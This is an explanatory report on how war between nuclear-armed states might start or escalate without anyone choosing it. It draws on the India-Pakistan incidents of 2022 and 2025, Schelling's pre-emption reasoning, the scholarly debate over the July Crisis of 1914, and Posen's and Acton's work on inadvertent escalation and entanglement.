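# Accidental war between nuclear-armed states and the comparison with 1914

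## When can a war be said to start by accident?

Accidental war is war that breaks out, or grows far beyond its first aims, without leaders on either side choosing that result. The idea took hold during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other with nuclear weapons and people feared that a false radar alarm might start a nuclear war. Scholars disagree about whether any war has begun by accident, and much of the disagreement is over what counts as an accident.

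On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew into Pakistan, which, like India, has nuclear weapons. It came down roughly 125 kilometres inside the country and damaged a wall in a residential area. Nobody had ordered the launch. *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) reports that India took two days to admit the misfire and attributed it to a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Five months later an inquiry blamed three officers for departing from procedure, and the air force dismissed them, according to *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (DW, 2022). The missile carried no warhead, relations between the two countries were fairly calm at the time, and Pakistan did not fire back.

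The other incident came on 10 May 2025, the last day of a four-day conflict, when India fired missiles at Nur Khan, an air base close to the body that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons. India ordered this launch, unlike the one in 2022, so the danger lay in how Pakistan might interpret it. In *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) reports that former Indian officers said the strike was not aimed at nuclear facilities. Pakistan's leaders could still have seen it as the start of a much larger attack, meant to destroy the command system they would need in order to retaliate. Pakistan did not act on that interpretation, and its leaders may never have held it.

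### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

McClafferty sorts such events using terms from *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller, Medeiros and colleagues, 2008), a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, for the US Air Force. *Dangerous Thresholds* defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold. A limit is a threshold, or red line, if at least one side treats crossing it as a significant change in the conflict.

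The words "at least one side" matter because thresholds are subjective and the two sides may not share them. In 1995, during NATO's bombing of Bosnian Serb forces, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles against an air-defence target because the missiles suited the job. Serb leaders took the new weapon as a major escalation. In 2025, an Indian spokesperson called India's opening strikes on Pakistan "non-escalatory" because they spared Pakistan's military, according to Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025). Pakistan still saw them as escalation. Intelligence about the enemy cannot always reveal its thresholds, because some form only when they are crossed. Morgan and colleagues doubt that even American leaders could say in advance how they would respond to an attack on their satellites, for example.

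Deliberate escalation is a step taken knowing that it will widen or intensify a conflict. Germany escalated deliberately in the First World War when it adopted unrestricted submarine warfare. It hoped to cripple the British war economy, but instead brought the United States into the war.

Inadvertent escalation is a deliberate act that crosses a threshold the actor did not know the opponent had. In late 1950, American-led United Nations forces drove north through Korea. Officials considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene, but China sent in its army, which prolonged the war by two years. Historians long assumed that China's threshold was the approach to the Yalu River, on its border with Korea. Chinese records now suggest that it was the 38th parallel, the old line between the two Koreas, much further south.

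Accidental escalation comes from an event that nobody ordered, such as a technical fault, a mistaken target or an unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the sustained bombing of British cities. The first bombing was an accident, but governments chose the steps that followed. Morgan and colleagues warn that their categories are ideal types and that real events often mix them, as the strike on Nur Khan did. One former Indian officer told McClafferty that hitting a target so near the nuclear site was "in a sense a message", which would make the strike deliberate escalation even though its worst possible consequence would have been inadvertent.

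### Where threats do no good

Distinguishing these mechanisms is useful because deterrence, the usual remedy for escalation, works on only one of them. Deterrence means persuading an opponent that some act will leave it worse off than holding back would, so the opponent must be weighing the act and know that it is escalation. A government heading for inadvertent escalation does not know that it has a choice to make, and Morgan and colleagues conclude that it needs to learn that its act would be escalation before threats can have any effect.

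A state may struggle to correct an adversary's misunderstanding. In 1950 China tried to warn Washington that it would intervene in the Korean War, but the warning was too subtle, and China did not realise that Washington had missed it. A state may also have good reason to keep quiet about its fears. An American political scientist could publish a warning that a conventional war in Europe might leave the Soviet Union open to a disarming nuclear attack, but Soviet leaders could hardly have said so publicly.

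Threats are even less useful against accidents, because people cannot be deterred from errors they do not know they are making, such as a navigator's mistake. Commanders reduce accidents through reliable equipment, training and clear orders on when troops may use force, but never eliminate them. These remedies can also conflict. A state that reassures its opponent lowers the risk that the opponent will misread a move, but may give the impression that it is afraid to fight. Measures that strengthen deterrence can make accidents more likely.

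This argument has a limit, because although deterrence cannot prevent a malfunction, somebody still has to decide how to respond to it. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote that "accidents do not cause war" and that decisions do. *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960) therefore treats accidental war as part of the problem of deterrence. Schelling had in mind a frightened government that decides within minutes, on bad information, believing that an attack may already be on its way. When a stray missile landed in Pakistan in March 2022, the government had no particular reason to expect war. It would have faced a different decision if the same missile had landed on the night of the Nur Khan strike.

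### Miscalculation, prevention and pre-emption

The term "accidental war" is often used loosely to also cover miscalculation and misperception, which are not accidents. A miscalculation is a deliberate act based on a wrong estimate of what the opponent will do or what a war will cost. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is a recent example. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, note that many Russian commanders reportedly did not know, even days beforehand, that they were going to war, and that battalions on the border carried only a few days' rations. Moscow chose the war but misjudged how long it would last. Misperception, a wrong belief about an opponent's intentions, capabilities or actions, often underlies miscalculation, but it can also lead to inadvertent escalation, as in Korea.

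Accidental war is also confused with wars that a state starts out of fear. A preventive war is one a state launches now because it expects its opponent to be stronger later. Pottinger and Turpin cite Israel's strike on Iraq in 1981 and the American invasion of 2003, both of which concerned nuclear weapons that Iraq was suspected of developing. A pre-emptive war is one a state launches because it believes its opponent is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967, although historians still argue about how close Egypt was to attacking. A state considering preventive war is looking years ahead and has time to think, but one considering pre-emption may have only hours, and much less if it fears nuclear missiles, so a false alarm can contribute to a decision to attack.

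Schelling's 1960 article explained the urge to pre-empt in words, but the reasoning can be written as a simple formula. Suppose a government believes there is a probability *p* that the enemy is about to strike. If it waits and the enemy strikes, it loses *B*. If it strikes first, it loses *A*, which is smaller because it has destroyed some of the enemy's weapons on the ground. If it waits and the enemy does not strike, it loses nothing. Striking first then seems to have the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *A*/*B*. With invented figures of 50 for *A* and 100 for *B*, a government would attack if it thought an enemy strike more likely than not. If *A* were 95, it would attack only if it were almost certain of an enemy strike.

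Second-strike capability on the other side, meaning the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, moves *A* towards *B*. It depends on keeping weapons where the enemy cannot destroy them all, such as under the sea, in hardened silos or on trucks that keep moving. Striking such a force first gains very little. Its owner benefits too, because a government that knows its weapons will survive can take a few minutes, or a few hours, to find out whether an alarm is real. The enemy, knowing this, has less reason to fear a panicky attack, so *p* falls on both sides. Schelling's corollary is that weapons suited to a surprise attack raise *B* for the opponent, the harm it expects from waiting, and so can make a nervous opponent more likely to attack.

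He also distinguished between a force prone to accidents and one prone to accidental war. Keeping bombers in the air around the clock may well cause more crashes than keeping them on the runway, but it may also make war less likely, because bombers already in the air survive a surprise attack and nobody has to launch them in haste. The scheme depends on what governments believe about their own weapons, and James Acton, in *Technology, Doctrine, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, observes that states tend to be pessimistic about whether their weapons would survive an attack. Some may therefore feel pressure to strike first even when their forces are fairly safe.

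### Starting without a decision, and outgrowing one

Accidental war raises two questions: whether a war can begin without anyone deciding to start it, and whether a war that someone chose can grow beyond what they chose. The evidence suggests different answers to the two.

The historical record favours the sceptics, who doubt that wars start by accident. The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey, on whom Pottinger and Turpin rely, examined nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth and found it difficult to name one that was accidental. Pottinger and Turpin add two mishaps between the United States and China: the mistaken American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and the collision of a Chinese fighter with an American spy plane in 2001. People died in both, but neither brought a serious prospect of war. On this view, an accident can at most give a pretext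 to a government that already wants to fight. In CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), Erik Lin-Greenberg makes the more guarded claim that truly inadvertent wars are rare. He points out that American leaders held back during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis after Soviet troops shot down one of their spy planes.

There are two reasons to doubt that this settles the question. Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, and Turpin are arguing for a policy in which Washington worries less about provoking Beijing over Taiwan and more about deterring it. The incidents of 1999 and 2001 also happened when neither government expected an attack, so they are weak evidence of what the same mishap would do at the height of a crisis, the case that worried Schelling.

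Whether a war counts as accidental also depends on how the term is defined. In September 1931, Japanese army officers seized the city of Mukden, in Manchuria, without authorisation from Tokyo. Blainey accepts that this was a rare case of soldiers acting on their own, but denies that it was an accident, since the officers knew what they were doing. Morgan and colleagues treat forces acting against their leaders' intentions as a standard source of accidental escalation. Both descriptions are accurate. If any decision by anybody makes a war intentional, then "no war is accidental" is close to true by definition, because somebody always gives an order. It seems more useful to ask who decided, and what they believed would happen if they waited.

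There is hardly any dispute that wars can grow in ways nobody intended. Even Blainey holds that their length and bloodiness are often unintended. Morgan and colleagues list many American wars that turned out quite differently from what their planners expected, including Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. This concession matters a great deal for nuclear-armed states, because the worst outcome, nuclear use, would most likely come late in a war that began with conventional weapons and limited aims. A sceptic can reply that somebody must still decide to use nuclear weapons, which is true, but they would be deciding under the conditions in which Schelling thought decisions least trustworthy.

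### The record between nuclear-armed states

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not acknowledge its arsenal. They have rarely fought one another directly.

| Year | States | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | China and the Soviet Union | Deadly clashes on their border |
| 1999 | India and Pakistan | The Kargil War, in the disputed territory of Kashmir |
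| 2019 | India and Pakistan | Air strikes on each other's territory, after a bombing in Kashmir killed 40 Indian paramilitary troops |
| 2020 | India and China | Brawls on the border; more than twenty soldiers died, without a shot fired |
| 2025 | India and Pakistan | Four days of missile, drone and artillery attacks, with fewer than 200 reported dead |

This list depends on how serious a clash must be to count. In a Stimson Center paper, Clary counts only 1969, 1999 and 2025 as serious, deadly hostilities, treats 2019 as a much smaller clash, and leaves out 2020 because the soldiers used no firearms and most died from blows, falls and cold. None of these fights led to nuclear use, and none was started by a technical fault. Mao Zedong authorised the Chinese side of the 1969 fighting, and McClafferty judges that the 2025 escalation was mainly deliberate. Five cases are too few to show that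 such fighting stays limited, and three of them involve the same pair of states.

With so little evidence to go on, people who want to know how a great war might start unwillingly nearly always turn to 1914. One reason is that in the July Crisis, the five weeks that led to the First World War, the powers responded to one another's mobilisations (the calling up, equipping and moving of armies to their wartime positions). A Cold War essay in The New York Review of Books raised the concern that American and Soviet warning systems might drive each other to higher alert in the same way, but faster, and produce a war that was "accidental" in the sense that neither side wanted it.

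The other attraction of 1914 is that writers still disagree about whether anyone lost control, despite a very full documentary record. An essay published by CIRSD, a foreign-policy research centre, observes that the origins of the Second World War have never been as controversial. A reviewer for The Sydney Institute complains that the title of Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) leaves many readers with the impression of an accident. The book itself may be subtler. Blainey thinks the leaders knew what they were doing and expected to win. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, according to a review published by H-Diplo/ISSF, accepts that Germany fought a preventive war and finds much the same thinking in Russia and France. Morgan and colleagues see a mixture of deliberate and inadvertent escalation.

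## Did Europe's leaders choose war in 1914 or lose control of events?

In 1914 Germany and Austria-Hungary were allies, as were France and Russia. Britain had understandings with both France and Russia but had not promised to fight. Serbia, a small kingdom on Austria-Hungary's southern border, looked to Russia for protection, and Serbian nationalists hoped to win the parts of Austria-Hungary where Serbs and other South Slavs lived. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, brought all of these states into war within six weeks. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) covers most of the documents that historians dispute. It is a forum with a main essay by Marc Trachtenberg and replies by the political scientist Dale Copeland and the historian Stephen Schuker.

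### From Sarajevo to the British declaration of war

On 28 June Gavrilo Princip, a young Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo. A Serbian army officer helped plan the murder, but historians still argue about how much the Serbian government knew. Austria-Hungary's leaders decided to use the assassination as grounds for war against Serbia, but first asked whether Germany would support them if Russia objected. On 5 and 6 July Kaiser Wilhelm II, the German emperor, and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised their support whatever followed. Historians call this the blank cheque. According to a diary account of the discussion on 5 July, those present thought Russia would stay out if Austria-Hungary moved quickly.

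Austria-Hungary did not deliver its ultimatum to Serbia until 23 July. It gave Serbia 48 hours to accept deliberately harsh terms, including that Austro-Hungarian officials take part in the murder inquiry on Serbian soil. On 24 and 25 July the Russian government decided to stand by Serbia even if that meant war, and ordered secret preparations that would let its army mobilise faster later. Serbia replied on the 25th, accepting most of the demands, at least in form, but refusing to admit foreign officials to the inquiry. Christopher Clark and some earlier historians think Serbia conceded much less than it seemed to.

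Serbia's reply impressed the Kaiser, among others. After reading it on the morning of 28 July, he concluded that no reason for war remained and suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, which lay on the border, and stop there until Serbia kept its promises. Bethmann did not send this "halt in Belgrade" proposal to Vienna until that evening. He weakened it and told the German ambassador not to give the impression that Berlin wanted to hold its ally back. By then Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia, about two weeks before its army could invade, because its foreign minister wanted to cut off outside mediation. Early on the 29th its gunboats shelled Belgrade from the Danube.

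Later on 29 July Russia ordered a partial mobilisation, against Austria-Hungary only. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, warned Germany that Britain would probably join a continental war, but said he could obtain satisfaction for Vienna if it accepted mediation. At three in the morning on 30 July Bethmann changed course, urging Vienna to negotiate and writing that Germany would not let its ally drag it "into a world conflagration". Vienna had not agreed by that afternoon, when Tsar Nicholas II gave in to his foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, and approved general mobilisation, which included the forces facing Germany.

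The German government heard the news the next morning and gave Russia twelve hours to back down. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August, and invaded Belgium on 4 August. Britain, a guarantor of Belgian neutrality, entered the war that night. Austria-Hungary, whose quarrel with Serbia had begun the crisis, did not declare war on Russia until 6 August.

### Why German mobilisation meant invasion

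Sazonov told the German ambassador on 29 July that in Russia, unlike in western Europe, mobilisation did not mean war, and that the Russian army could stay under arms for weeks without crossing the frontier. In a recent precedent, Russian and Austro-Hungarian troops stood ready on their common border from December 1912 to March 1913, during a war in the Balkans, and the crisis ended peacefully.

Germany could not wait in this way. Its generals expected to fight France and Russia at the same time, and under the Schlieffen Plan they would send most of the army west through Belgium to defeat France before the slower Russian mobilisation was complete. Every day that Russia gained made the plan less likely to work. German troops also had to seize the Belgian fortress of Liège within days of mobilising, and the General Staff had stopped preparing any alternative deployment after 1912, so mobilising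 meant invading. About a week before the Russian order, Bethmann said that if Russia mobilised, Germany could hardly go on talking, because it would have to strike at once to have any chance of winning.

Trachtenberg takes the secrecy around Russia's military preparations as proof that the Russian and French governments knew they were running a risk, since harmless measures would not have needed hiding. A Russian document of November 1912 recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to calm the enemy's fears while preparations went ahead. On 29 July 1914 Sazonov falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. The next day the French advised the Russians to say they were slowing their preparations but to continue them anyway.

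### The case that leaders lost control

The British historian A.J.P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that the general staffs had tied their plans to such exact railway schedules that diplomacy ran out of time once one power mobilised. Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962) describes heads of state who tried to back away from war but were forced on by the schedules.

The evening of 1 August is a fair test of this theory. Just after signing the mobilisation order, the Kaiser heard that Britain was promising to keep France neutral. Overjoyed, he told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, to stop the deployment in the west. Moltke protested that the whole army would fall into disarray and that patrols had already entered Luxembourg. His protest fits Taylor's theory, but Schuker points out that he then had to comply. The advance resumed only because the report from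 London was mistaken. The Tsar had shown the same authority on 29 July, when his chief of staff told him that a general mobilisation could not be stopped. He answered "stop it all the same", and the mobilisation stopped for a day.

The test is imperfect because the Kaiser's order stood for only a few hours, and nobody found out whether the railways could have coped with a longer pause. But it does suggest that rulers could still halt their armies. Decisions made in peacetime had left the Kaiser with no other plan to replace the one he had halted.

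In a 1984 article, the American political scientist Stephen Van Evera blamed the war on a "cult of the offensive", the belief among European armies that whoever attacks first gains a large advantage. In the formula given earlier, this belief makes *A* look far smaller than *B*, so that even a modest suspicion seems to justify striking first. Four years of trench fighting showed the belief to be wrong, because defenders had the advantage.

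If this belief had governed the final days, the powers would probably have raced to strike first. Bethmann instead held back German mobilisation until Russia had ordered its own, so that the German public and, he hoped, the British would see Russia as the aggressor. France pulled its troops ten kilometres back from the border, largely to reassure Britain. Both governments accepted a military disadvantage for a political gain. Offensive thinking had done its damage earlier, by producing a German war plan that Russian preparations would undermine. On 28 July Moltke wrote that Germany's military position was growing worse from day to day. By then, according to research by the historian Ulrich Trumpener that Trachtenberg uses, German intelligence was detecting a good deal of Russia's activity. The generals therefore had reason to be alarmed, but their alarm did not determine what Bethmann did.

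Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* offers a looser version of lost control. He traces the war to rapid exchanges between governments that had little understanding of or trust in one another, and he gives attention to Serbia, Russia and France, which many earlier accounts had treated as bystanders or victims. He declines to look for a culprit. His title suggests that leaders did not see where they were going. The Russian decisions of 24 and 25 July are a good test of this, because Clark himself stresses that they made a general war much more likely. The ministers also tried to conceal these decisions, which people unaware of the danger would not do. The head of the Russian army's mobilisation section later wrote that the war was already settled by then and that the telegrams that followed were only for show. Trachtenberg thinks this is probably too extreme.

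In Berlin, though, there was real misperception. A Bavarian diplomat reported on 18 July that Arthur Zimmermann, a senior official in the German Foreign Office, was counting on Russia to bluff, and as late as 30 July Bethmann was unsure whether the Russian and French measures were serious. The Russians were hiding their preparations from a government already inclined to doubt their resolve. This evidence fits Clark's account of mistrust better than it fits his title, *The Sleepwalkers*. According to Mombauer's 2015 review of the debate, *Guilt or Responsibility?*, the German historian Michael Epkenhans would drop the word "sleepwalkers" altogether because he thinks the leaders knew exactly what they were doing or failing to do.

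### The case that Germany chose war

The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in two books, published in 1961 and 1969, that Germany's leaders decided in early July 1914 to use the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand to start a continental war, as part of a bid for world power. He had spent years working in recently opened archives. His argument caused a scandal in West Germany, where conservative colleagues accused him of disgracing his own country and the government withdrew funding for his American lecture tour. Fischer also traced the decision back to a meeting on 8 December 1912, at which Moltke told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and should come soon, and the navy asked for a delay. Nearly all historians have since abandoned the claim that the decision dates from that meeting, and in 1988 Fischer denied having made it.

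One of Fischer's main pieces of evidence was a letter of 18 July 1914 from Gottlieb von Jagow, the head of the German Foreign Office, to the ambassador in London. Fischer summarised it as saying that a struggle between Teuton and Slav was bound to come and that now was the best moment for Germany. Trachtenberg found no such struggle in the text. Jagow had reasoned that Russia was not ready to fight, so it would want to avoid war and might let Austria-Hungary deal with Serbia alone. Schuker replies that Fischer's wording was loose but his reading fair, because Jagow added that, although he did not want a preventive war, Germany must not shrink from one if the opportunity came. Taking the letter as a whole, Jagow seems to have hoped for a small war and been willing to accept a large one, which is serious but falls short of planning it.

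Another of Fischer's errors is harder to excuse. He quoted Bethmann as conceding on 30 July that Russia's general mobilisation was understandable. Bethmann was in fact repeating Sazonov's defence of the partial mobilisation. He could not have meant the general mobilisation, because Berlin did not hear of it until the next day. Other historians then copied the quotation. Schuker says in mitigation that Fischer worked through an enormous mass of files with little help and that the English editions were heavily cut. That may explain the mistake, but correcting it still removes an important part of the argument against Germany.

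Lieber (2007), an American political scientist, holds that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open". He argues that they provoked the war to dominate the continent, knew that it would almost certainly be long and bloody, and did not lose control of events or attack for fear that their enemies would move first. In a memorandum of 28 July, Moltke predicted a war that would "annihilate for decades the civilisation of almost all Europe", which supports Lieber's claim that they knew how bad the war would be. As early as 1905 Moltke had expected a war against France alone to be long and exhausting, and some General Staff studies before 1914 concluded that the army could not surround and destroy the French as the Schlieffen Plan required.

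But other witnesses were more confident. Mombauer cites a Bavarian envoy in Berlin who wrote on 3 August that he shared the military's belief in success, and she thinks German leaders may have felt superior for the moment and equally afraid of the future. Lieber also denies that the Schlieffen Plan was a blueprint for quick victory, and specialists still disagree about how to read the plan. Lieber's claim about motive is the weakest part of his argument, because in July Bethmann talked much more about the growth of Russia than about ruling Europe. Bethmann's secretary, Kurt Riezler, wrote in his diary after one of their conversations that "the future belongs to Russia".

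Copeland accepts that fear was the motive but still concludes that Germany wanted the war. He asks how each government ranked the possible outcomes. In the game that theorists call chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each would rather swerve than crash but hopes the other will swerve first. In deadlock, one driver prefers the crash. Copeland thinks Trachtenberg sees the German government as playing chicken, and he argues for a different ranking.

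| Germany's order of preference | If Germany was playing chicken | If Germany wanted war, as Copeland argues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | War between Austria-Hungary and Serbia only | Continental war with Austria-Hungary fighting alongside |
| 2 | Negotiated settlement | War between Austria-Hungary and Serbia only |
| 3 | Peace as it stood in June | Negotiated settlement |
| 4 | Continental war with Austria-Hungary fighting alongside | Peace as it stood in June |
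| 5 | Continental war without Austria-Hungary | Continental war without Austria-Hungary |

Copeland bases the second ranking partly on Riezler's diary. On 8 July Bethmann said that if war came from the east, so that Germany was fighting for Austria-Hungary, it could win. If the Tsar did not want war, or France advised peace, Germany "still" had the prospect of splitting its opponents. Copeland takes "still" to mean that the diplomatic victory was second best. This reading depends heavily on one word, in pages that some historians suspect Riezler rewrote later. Bethmann could have said the same thing if he was gambling and content with either result.

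Copeland's other evidence is better. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, weeks before it meant to fight there and with no military reason to do so. Its ultimatum the day before had threatened only mobilisation, and its civilian leaders hid the planned declaration from every general except Moltke. Copeland infers that they wanted to stop Russia and Austria-Hungary from settling their dispute at the last minute. He also notes that when the Kaiser halted the western advance, Moltke burst out that all they needed now was for Russia to back off as well.

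That seems decisive about Moltke, who had been calling for war since 1912, but less so about Bethmann, who urged Vienna to negotiate in telegrams he sent in the early hours of 30 July. Copeland believes the civilian leaders never wavered in trying to bring on a general war, and that they delayed in order to put the blame on Russia. The telegrams could have been written for the record, since governments expected to publish their correspondence, and Germany published a selection within days. Still, if Bethmann really preferred a continental war to every other outcome, urging Vienna to negotiate was risky, because Vienna might have agreed.

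Copeland reasonably asks why Bethmann and Moltke encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia in July 1914, when both had written to Vienna advising against it during the earlier Balkan crisis, in February 1913. Bethmann had warned then that Russia could hardly stand by. Copeland argues that by July 1914 Germany had finished expanding its army and widening the Kiel Canal for its battleships. Trachtenberg answers that in 1913 Bethmann was trying to restrain Austria-Hungary, and so had good reason to stress the danger from Russia. Both explanations fit the letters, but Bethmann had also told Vienna that a better opportunity might be coming, which is easier to reconcile with Copeland's.

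### Trachtenberg's gamble and the replies to it

Trachtenberg argues that the talks to avert war became serious only because war had become likely. He grants that Russia's general mobilisation cut them short, but he rejects the idea that military plans overwhelmed a diplomacy that was about to succeed. On the night of 29 to 30 July Bethmann was reacting to news of Russia's partial mobilisation and to Grey's warning, and without the danger he would probably have gone on backing Vienna. This was brinkmanship, pressing an opponent by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. A military measure that convinces the opponent you are serious can also convince him that war is coming and that he had better fight it now. Trachtenberg thinks either effect could have prevailed in 1914. He is also struck by how little thought any government gave to the terms of a settlement, especially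 to how Austria-Hungary might get satisfaction without destroying Serbia's independence.

He agrees with Fischer that Germany's leaders thought about preventive war, as Bethmann admitted in 1918, but argues that their opponents did too. General de Castelnau, the second most senior officer in the French army, wrote on 30 July that France would never find a better occasion for war. The same day a Russian attaché saw "unconcealed joy" among French staff officers, and a day later a Bavarian officer saw beaming faces in the War Ministry in Berlin. On 6 August Raymond Poincaré, the French president, feared that Germany might accept an American offer to mediate, because a peace without victory would leave Germany as strong as before. In Russia the war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, had argued in November 1912 that war was unavoidable and that starting it early would be to Russia's advantage.

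Copeland replies that a government that would rather fight a war it believes is certain beside an ally than alone has not chosen war over peace. France and Russia were growing stronger together and expected Russia to complete its military programme around 1917, so they had good reason to wait. Schuker adds that in Paris and St Petersburg such talk came mainly from soldiers, who had little political power, while in Berlin the government shared it. He also thinks Germany's fears were largely imaginary, because it had no intelligence that a rearmed Russia would attack. Robert Jervis, the political scientist who introduces the forum, finds those fears more reasonable than Schuker does.

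The replies seriously weaken the French and Russian examples. Poincaré was talking about how to end a war that had already begun. Castelnau was writing when war looked almost certain, and Trachtenberg himself reports that Castelnau thought a year's delay would suit France better on technical grounds. He adds that Sukhomlinov, despite his boasting, was privately trying to warn Sazonov how weak Russia was. Germany's conduct in 1914 fits the definition of preventive war, while that of France and Russia mostly does not. An important part of Trachtenberg's parallel still holds, because Russia and France, before anyone had attacked them, took steps that they knew might lead to a general war.

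### What historians now accept, and what they still dispute

Mombauer finds that historians agree on more than their disputes suggest. They no longer think that the war was inevitable, or that alliances, arms races and other impersonal forces produced it by themselves. They think that particular people made decisions and could have chosen differently. Few still believe that any government went to war to escape trouble at home. Historians widely agree that several leaders saw the danger of a European war and went on regardless, and that none of them intended a world war lasting years and killing millions. Most also accept that nobody can explain the crisis by studying only one capital, as Fischer largely did.

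In this report's terms, most historians no longer think the war was an accident, but they would accept that there was a good deal of miscalculation. The 2017 forum did not narrow the remaining dispute. Copeland and Schuker still hold Germany mainly responsible, and Trachtenberg thinks the question of responsibility is as much moral as historical. Jervis doubts that any consensus will last.

Much of the disagreement is about three steps in the last week of July. One is Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on Serbia. The American historian Sean McMeekin plays it down, arguing that everyone already knew what Vienna wanted. Mombauer objects that wanting a war is different from declaring one while other governments are still proposing mediation. She seems right, given that the Austro-Hungarian army was not ready to invade.

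Russia's mobilisation is the step that matters most for the idea of a war by accident. McMeekin calls the partial mobilisation a fiction because, in his view, Russia had no workable plan for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone. The German historian Gerd Krumeich sees it as armed diplomacy, which Russia had practised before and which left room to talk. Keith Neilson insisted that preparing a defence is not the same as attacking first. That is true of Russian mobilisation taken by itself, but Sazonov had good reason to expect Germany to attack in response.

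Historians also disagree about Britain. Clark calls Grey's efforts at mediation half-hearted, but Thomas Otte, who wrote a detailed study of the crisis, believes Grey was sincere. Luigi Albertini, an Italian journalist whose history of the war's origins remains a standard work, thought Grey said the right things about a week too late. On 31 July Grey was prepared to tell France and Russia that Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences if they refused a reasonable German proposal, but by then Russia had mobilised. In Trachtenberg's summary, the Russians moved too fast, the British moved too slowly, and the Germans showed an interest in a settlement only at the very end.

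Better documents may not settle who was most to blame, because historians can agree on what a government did and still disagree about whether it was entitled to run the risk. Trachtenberg illustrates this by comparing 1914 with the Cuban missile crisis. By one account, President Kennedy thought in 1962 that his policy carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war. The Soviet Union backed down, and most people regard Kennedy as a hero. Germany's leaders also took a great risk, but Russia did not back down. Trachtenberg asks whether it makes sense to judge Kennedy and Germany's leaders so differently because of what their opponents did. A critic might answer that Kennedy, unlike Moltke, plainly hoped the other side would give way.

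## How could fighting between nuclear-armed states escalate without anyone choosing it?

In 1914 Russia's mobilisation undermined a German war plan that depended on speed, whatever Russia intended. Similarly, a state at war with a nuclear power might use conventional strikes that weaken the forces its opponent needs for nuclear retaliation, even if it targets no nuclear weapons. The opponent would have to guess whether that was the purpose.

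### Ordinary strikes that weaken nuclear forces

The political scientist Barry Posen worked out this danger by studying how NATO expected to fight the Soviet Union. *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (Posen, 1982) began with the seas around northern Norway, near the waters where the Soviet navy kept many of its nuclear missile submarines. To protect the convoys that would bring American troops across the Atlantic, NATO's navies expected to hunt Soviet attack submarines, some of them close to their bases. The NATO crews could hardly have avoided threatening the missile submarines too. Soviet leaders would have seen part of their second-strike capability disappear, even though NATO would have considered the hunt a defense of its shipping.

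Posen (1992), in *Inadvertent Escalation*, extended the argument to land and air warfare. Aircraft sent against an invading army, for example, first have to destroy radars and anti-aircraft missiles, which would also open gaps for nuclear bombers. Posen describes the resulting pressure to escalate as a natural part of conventional war that requires neither a mindless accident nor a leader who wants to use nuclear weapons. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, identifies three causes in Posen's account. Armed forces prefer offensive plans, commanders in the confusion of battle do not know exactly what they have hit, and steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe.

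Escalation could begin when one side bombs a target for conventional military reasons, unaware that the strike also weakens the other side's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The other side cannot see those reasons, only the damage to its ability to retaliate. Acton lists what a frightened government might do next: let field commanders launch on their own authority, issue nuclear threats to deter further attacks or, in the worst case, use a few nuclear weapons first. The side that began the bombing might easily mistake any of these for unprovoked preparation for nuclear war.

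If a state uses conventional strikes to deliberately wear down an enemy's nuclear forces, a nuclear reply is not inadvertent escalation, as Avey (2023) points out in *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review essay on nuclear deterrence. But the enemy may be unable to tell whether the strikes on its nuclear forces were deliberate. According to Acton, some Chinese strategists suspect that the United States might destroy China's nuclear missiles one at a time and call each strike an accident.

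### Missiles, radars and satellites with two jobs

The problem is worse when the same equipment serves both conventional and nuclear war, which specialists call entanglement. A report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, describes three forms. Some missiles and aircraft can carry either kind of warhead, some nuclear and conventional forces are mixed together or share support, and some non-nuclear weapons can threaten nuclear forces or their command systems.

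Early-warning satellites are an example of a command system at risk. They detect missile launches, so they would warn the United States of a nuclear attack, but they also help its regional defences shoot down conventional missiles. A country losing a conventional war against the United States might attack the satellites so that more of its conventional missiles got through. Washington could reasonably suspect that the attacker wanted to blind it before a nuclear strike. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, calls this "misinterpreted warning".

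He also describes a pressure he calls the "damage-limitation window". The United States plans, in a nuclear war, to destroy as many enemy nuclear weapons as it can before the enemy fires them, and it needs working satellites and communications to do so. If it expected to lose them during the conventional fighting, it might fear that its chance to limit the damage would be gone by the time the war turned nuclear. After some readers took this to mean that such operations would succeed, Acton added a preface explaining that they would almost certainly fail against Russia or China. But political leaders may not know that, and may not want to give up the option. When they compare *A*, the loss from attacking, with *B*, the loss from waiting and being attacked, they can only use what they believe *A* to be.

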